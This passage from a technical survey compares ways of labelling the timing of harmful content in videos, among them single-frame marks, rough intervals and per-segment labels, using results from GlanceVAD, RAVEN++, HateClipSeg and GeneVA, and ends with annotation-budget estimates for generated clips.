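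An experiment by Ma and colleagues fits this advice. They compared training on human clicks, which cluster near the middle of an action, with training on clicks placed at random within it. Human clicks were better for finding a single correct frame (60.2 against 57.6 average precision), but random clicks were better for finding intervals with a temporal IoU of at least 0.7 (11.8 against 9.7).

Very brief events are hard to mark with a click, because people take about a quarter of a second to react, and by then the chef's wound is no longer on screen. The annotation tool should let the annotator step back through the frames before placing the mark.

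### What the marks gained

In Ma and colleagues' 2020 results, timestamps closed most of the gap between clip labels and exact boundaries. The table shows average precision over intervals, averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.1 to 0.7.

| Training labels | GTEA | BEOID | THUMOS14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clip labels | 7.0 | 8.7 | 30.8 |
| One frame per event | 31.0 | 30.1 | 40.6 |
| Exact start and end | 31.5 | 33.6 | 43.8 |

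The gain was largest on GTEA and BEOID, where one video contains several kinds of action and a clip label gives little help in telling them apart.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *GlanceVAD*, brought the idea closer to harm. They marked one frame of each event in the training videos of UCF-Crime and XD-Violence, which came to between two and three marks per eventful video. They turn each selected segment into a smooth bump instead of a block of ones. A bump centred on time $\mu_i$ with radius $r$ contributes

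$$f_i(t) = \exp\left(-\frac{(t-\mu_i)^2}{2r^2}\right),$$

and the rescaled sum of the bumps is the target score for every segment. The stretch grows with a cutoff of 90 percent of the marked segment's score. This relative cutoff matters early in training, when all scores are low and a fixed cutoff would select almost nothing.

They added the marks to an existing detector called UR-DMU and varied how many eventful training videos had them:

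| Labels on eventful training videos | UCF-Crime, all test videos (AUC) | UCF-Crime, videos with an event (AUC) | XD-Violence (average precision) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clip labels on all | 86.54 | 70.52 | 82.40 |
| Marks on a quarter, clip labels on the rest | 89.06 | 76.52 | 88.23 |
| Marks on a quarter, the rest left out | 88.43 | 76.24 | 87.75 |
| Marks on all | 91.96 | 84.94 | 89.40 |

The middle column, again the best measure of localization, shows the largest gain, at 14 points. A quarter of the marks gave about two fifths of that gain, and more than four fifths of the gain on XD-Violence. More surprisingly, the third row shows that once a quarter of the eventful videos had marks, adding the other three quarters with clip labels raised the middle column by only 0.3 points.

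The method tolerates inaccurate timestamps in surveillance footage. Randomly shifting them by 100 frames lowered the AUC on eventful videos from 84.94 to 80.28, still far above the result with clip labels. In a 120-frame generated clip, the same shift could move a timestamp across most of the clip.

Newer methods use marks to choose among candidate intervals. In *Learning High-Quality Pseudo-Labels for Point-Supervised Temporal Action Localization*, Zhenying Fang takes the candidates that contain a mark and multiplies three numbers for each: the model's confidence, a penalty for covering other marks, and a measure of how central the mark is. For a mark at time $p$ and a candidate from $s$ to $e$, the last of these is

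$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{|p-(s+e)/2|}{(e-s)/2}.$$

It is 1 when the mark is in the middle and 0 at an edge, because people tend to click near the middle. The candidate with the highest product becomes the training interval. Further rounds adjust its boundaries using the other candidates and the predictions of the detector being trained.

The table compares methods on THUMOS14, where the actions are mostly sports.

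| Training labels | Method | Average precision, IoU 0.3 to 0.7 | Average precision, IoU 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clip labels | Best listed, 2026 | 48.0 | 21.5 |
| One frame per event | SF-Net, 2020 | 31.6 | 12.0 |
| One frame per event | Fang, 2026 | 61.8 | 35.5 |
| Exact start and end | Best listed, 2026 | 72.7 | 60.1 |

The best method using clip labels now beats the 2020 method that used marks, so six years of better methods raised scores more than the marks did. Among recent methods, marks still add about 14 points. They add much less on ActivityNet, where the best averages are 29.0 with clip labels and 30.9 with marks. Most videos there contain one long action, so it is usually clear which event the label refers to, and the scores depend on precise boundaries that a mark doesn't supply.

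### Frames chosen by the tool

Annotators can also label frames without having to search for them. In Yoshida and colleagues' method, the annotation tool picks frames at regular intervals, and an annotator labels each one with the action it shows, if any. On THUMOS14, labelling a frame every 30 seconds took 22 seconds per minute of video, which was less than a clip label took. Annotators also label background frames, which they don't do in ordinary point supervision.

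With those sparse labels, their model reached an average precision of 44.3 on THUMOS14, and labeling one frame every three seconds raised it to 52.1. Labeling at that interval could work well for sustained harm but is a poor choice for brief harm, because a wound visible for a quarter of a second would appear in a labeled frame in only one of twelve clips.

### Rough and exact intervals

A rough interval gives a start and an end without requiring the annotator to get either exactly right. Video advertising provides the clearest example of how to train on such labels. *RAVEN++* (Ji, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a model built at Tencent that identifies the rule an advertisement breaks, gives the start and end of the violation and explains its decision. Both this model and its predecessor, RAVEN, use a collection of 38,000 training videos that combines a large set of coarse annotations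 with a small set of precise ones.

Training has three stages. In the first, the model learns about advertisements and moderation rules from questions and answers. In the second, it trains on the large, noisy set with reinforcement learning, earning rewards for a well-formed answer, the right verdict, the right category and sub-category, sound reasoning and accurate timing. The timing reward is added only in the last phase of this second stage, once the model has learned to recognize violations.

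The third stage uses the small, precise set. If the model misses a violation or names the wrong main category, it learns directly from the correct answer. If it names the right category but its timing is poor, training continues with reinforcement learning and gives that example extra weight.

The timing reward adds the temporal IoU between the predicted and annotated intervals to a term for how closely their ends agree. Rough labels are useful because of the IoU term. If a violation lasts from 10 to 20 seconds and the annotator marks 8 to 20, a correct prediction still has an IoU of 0.83, while a prediction that doesn't overlap the label has an IoU of 0. Annotation errors in both directions should largely cancel over many videos, but if annotators always start too early, the model will learn to do the same.

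Rough intervals are less useful for brief harm. If an annotator puts a one-second interval around the chef's wound, a correct quarter-second prediction gets an overlap score of only 0.25, and a model that reproduces the annotator's error scores higher.

The table shows the mean temporal IoU for three models. The deployed test ran for one day on a fifth of a live advertising platform's traffic.

| Model | Company test set | Deployed test | MultiHateClip |
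|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, fine-tuned | 0.456 | 0.478 | 0.384 |
| RAVEN | 0.555 | 0.563 | 0.435 |
| RAVEN++ | 0.647 | 0.662 | 0.487 |

The stage with precise labels raised the IoU from 0.587 to 0.647. Some of that gain may come from the new training procedure instead of the labels, because Ji and colleagues changed both at once. They also don't report annotation times or how many of the 38,000 videos had precise labels, so a developer can't work out the best mixture from their results. When they trained on three kinds of violation and tested on two others, the IoU was 0.463, which suggests that timing learned for one kind of harm only partly transfers to others.

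To mark exact boundaries, annotators have to rewind and find the first and last frames of the event. On THUMOS14, at an IoU threshold of 0.7, the best method trained on exact boundaries scored 60.1, while Fang's method with one mark per event scored 35.5. Precise boundaries matter mainly for trimming.

Exact boundaries are also reliable only if annotators agree on them, and in UCF-Crime they agreed poorly on when events ended. Generated clips should be easier to label because they are short enough to check frame by frame, as CaC's annotators did for visual defects.

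### A label on every segment

In *HateClipSeg*, Wang, Wang and Lee (2025) split the videos into segments before anyone labelled them, which avoided arguments about boundaries. Software transcribed the speech and split each video at the ends of sentences. It also split silent stretches of more than 20 seconds wherever the scene changed. This produced 11,714 segments, averaging 8.84 seconds, from 435 YouTube and BitChute videos.

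Ten students annotated the videos in pairs, in three stages. Each annotator first labelled the whole video, gave the categories of any offensive content and picked out the segments where it appeared. The pair then compared answers and discussed disagreements, using evidence such as timestamps and quotes. Finally, each annotator answered the unresolved questions again. If a pair still disagreed about whether a video was offensive, a third person decided.

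The team report a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.817 for whole videos. This measure of agreement is 1 when annotators always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance. For individual segments, alpha was 0.715 before discussion and 0.757 after it, so annotators found it harder to agree on where the offence was than on whether there was any.

This much labelling takes a lot of time. The paper doesn't give annotation times, but playing all the videos once for both members of each pair would take about 58 hours, not counting pauses or discussion.

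Wang and colleagues then trained ActionFormer, a standard network for locating actions, on the labels. Using only the video frames, it found 85 percent of the offensive segments at an IoU threshold of 0.3, but fewer than half of its predictions were correct. F1, which combines those two rates, was 59.4 at that threshold and 31.0 at a threshold of 0.7. Adding speech and sound lowered F1 at the 0.7 threshold slightly, to 29.4.

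Classifying segments was also difficult, even with the boundaries given. A fine-tuned language model that received each segment already cut out, with its transcript and one frame, classified 69.6 percent correctly. Since 55 percent of all segments are normal, this is a modest result for a model trained on a label for every segment. The study has no version trained on clip labels for comparison, so it doesn't show how much the segment labels helped.

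Two of the three *HateClipSeg* authors later built a moderation tool called SafeLens (Wang, Raharja and colleagues, 2026), which is unrelated to the guardrail of the same name by Nahin and colleagues. The tool splits a video into segments in much the same way as the dataset does, then collects each segment's speech, any on-screen text, and a written description of a frame every five seconds. A small language model fine-tuned on *HateClipSeg* gives each segment a verdict, a confidence score, a one-sentence reason and a list of harm categories. A reviewer sees the flagged segments on a timeline and can jump to any of them.

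The paper demonstrates the tool but gives no accuracy figures. In one example the tool flags an 18-second stretch, and in another it merges several events into a two-minute one. Stretches this long are useful in a long video of somebody talking, but they would not help with the chef clip, which is shorter than the average segment in *HateClipSeg*. Generated clips need much finer segments, such as the one-second ones in DenseDPO.

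### What people mark in generated video

In *GeneVA*, Kang, Silva and colleagues (2025) asked people to locate faults in 16,356 videos generated by Sora, Pika and VideoCrafter2. The faults are visual, such as distorted shapes and impossible motion, but the project is a good guide to what annotators do when the form lets them mark a location.

Crowd workers watched each video to the end and then went back through it to mark faults. For each fault they chose a category, wrote a description and could draw a box around it. If they drew one box where the fault began and another where it ended, the tool filled in the boxes for the frames between, so two drawings were enough to record the fault's start and end. Workers marked an average of about 0.8 to 1.6 faults per video, depending on the generator and on whether the video matched its prompt.

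In pilot studies, participants disagreed about what counted as a fault, so Kang and colleagues set a limit of five per video and asked for the most noticeable ones. That limit is reasonable for visual quality, but in safety labeling it would mean that an unmarked frame could still show harm. Each video also had only one annotator, so nobody can measure how often two people would have marked the same fault.

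People also rated each video's overall quality from 1 to 7. Videos with lower ratings tended to have more of their frames and picture area covered by boxes, but the correlation was only −0.26. A whole-clip rating therefore only weakly predicts how much of the clip a person would mark. This fits the finding that people give duration little weight when they judge an experience as a whole.

A detector trained on boxes from 800 of the videos reached an average precision of 13 percent at a lenient overlap threshold of 0.25, compared with about 1 percent for guessing. A detector trained on a larger set might do considerably better.

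### Segment labels proposed by a model

A developer who can't afford human timestamps could use a vision-language model to propose start and end times for any harm in each clip, then check these against the human clip labels. If a clip is correctly labelled safe, any times proposed for it must be wrong, so the developer can discard them.

Suppose there are 250 harmful clips and 750 safe ones. The model proposes an interval in 200 of the harmful clips, 140 of them correct, and in 75 of the safe ones, so 51 percent of its proposals are correct. Discarding the proposals in safe clips raises this to 70 percent without using any annotator time. It doesn't remove the 60 wrong proposals in harmful clips, where the model may have selected the close-up of the knife instead of the wound. If many of the discarded proposals show knives, the developer has a reason to distrust proposals of knives in the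 harmful clips too. People could then mark the harm in the 50 harmful clips for which the model proposed nothing.

Nobody seems to have published a test of this combination, but several results suggest what to expect from its parts:

- **Whether a flagged video is harmful.** To select videos for *HateClipSeg*, Wang and colleagues used a fine-tuned model that predicted hate in 435 of 4,745 videos. Annotators found something offensive in 380 of the 435, or 87 percent, but hate in only 194, or 45 percent. They did not label the rejected videos, so the number of misses is unknown.
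- **Whether automatic cuts fall in sensible places.** The same team inspected 250 of their automatic segments and found that 90 percent contained a complete sentence or scene. This says nothing about whether a model would label the segments correctly.
- **Whether a proposed interval is accurate.** Fang measured this on sports videos where a person had already marked a frame of each action. Choosing the candidate with the highest confidence gave an IoU of at least 0.7 for 39.9 percent of actions. Using the position of the marks as well raised this to 55.1 percent, and refinement during training to 62.4 percent.

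The last result is the most relevant. More than a third of the intervals were still inaccurate with human help, but the candidates came from a specialized localizer, and a strong vision-language model of late 2026 might do better. A developer should check a few hundred candidates by hand before training on them.

### A budget in annotator hours

Whether timestamps are worth the annotation time depends on what else annotators could have done with it. The experiments on UCF-Crime allow a rough comparison. Its training set has 810 eventful videos of about four minutes each, or 54 hours of footage. At the speed Yoshida and colleagues measured on THUMOS14, clip labels for all of them would take about 24 hours. In the same time, annotators could mark timestamps in 41 percent of the videos.

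The table repeats this calculation with other measured speeds. The last column gives an estimated AUC on eventful test videos, interpolated between Zhang and colleagues' results for different shares of marked videos, with the unmarked eventful videos left out of training. This estimate assumes the harmless training videos are already available and cost the same either way.

| Source of the annotation speeds | Eventful videos marked in the same time | Estimated AUC |
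|---|---|---|
| Clip labels only | None | 70.5 |
| Yoshida and colleagues, GTEA | 31% | 77 |
| Yoshida and colleagues, THUMOS14 | 41% | 78 |
| Ma and colleagues, GTEA | 90% | 83 |

Marking fewer videos gives better results than clip-labeling more of them at every measured annotation speed. This would hold even if a mark took four times as long as a clip label, since marks on a quarter of the videos gave 76.2.

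No measured annotation times exist for generated clips, so the next budget uses guesses. Suppose a developer has 100 annotator hours and one clip in four is harmful, as in SafeSora. Assume that watching and labelling a five-second clip takes 20 seconds. For a harmful clip, marking one frame adds 10 seconds, marking exact boundaries adds 40, and judging 20 segments adds 100. Safe clips need no timing work.

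| Timing recorded | Average time per clip | Clips labelled | Harmful clips with timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 seconds | 18,000 | 0 |
| One marked frame | 22.5 seconds | 16,000 | 4,000 |
| Exact start and end | 30 seconds | 12,000 | 3,000 |
| Every segment | 45 seconds | 8,000 | 2,000 |

Marking one frame per harmful clip looks like the best default for training. The developer would have to give up 11 percent of the clip labels to do it. On UCF-Crime, removing a quarter of the eventful videos with clip labels lowered the AUC on eventful videos by 3 points, while marking a quarter of them raised it by 6. Exact boundaries make more sense for the test set. Adding them to 200 brief and 200 sustained events would take about four and a half hours.
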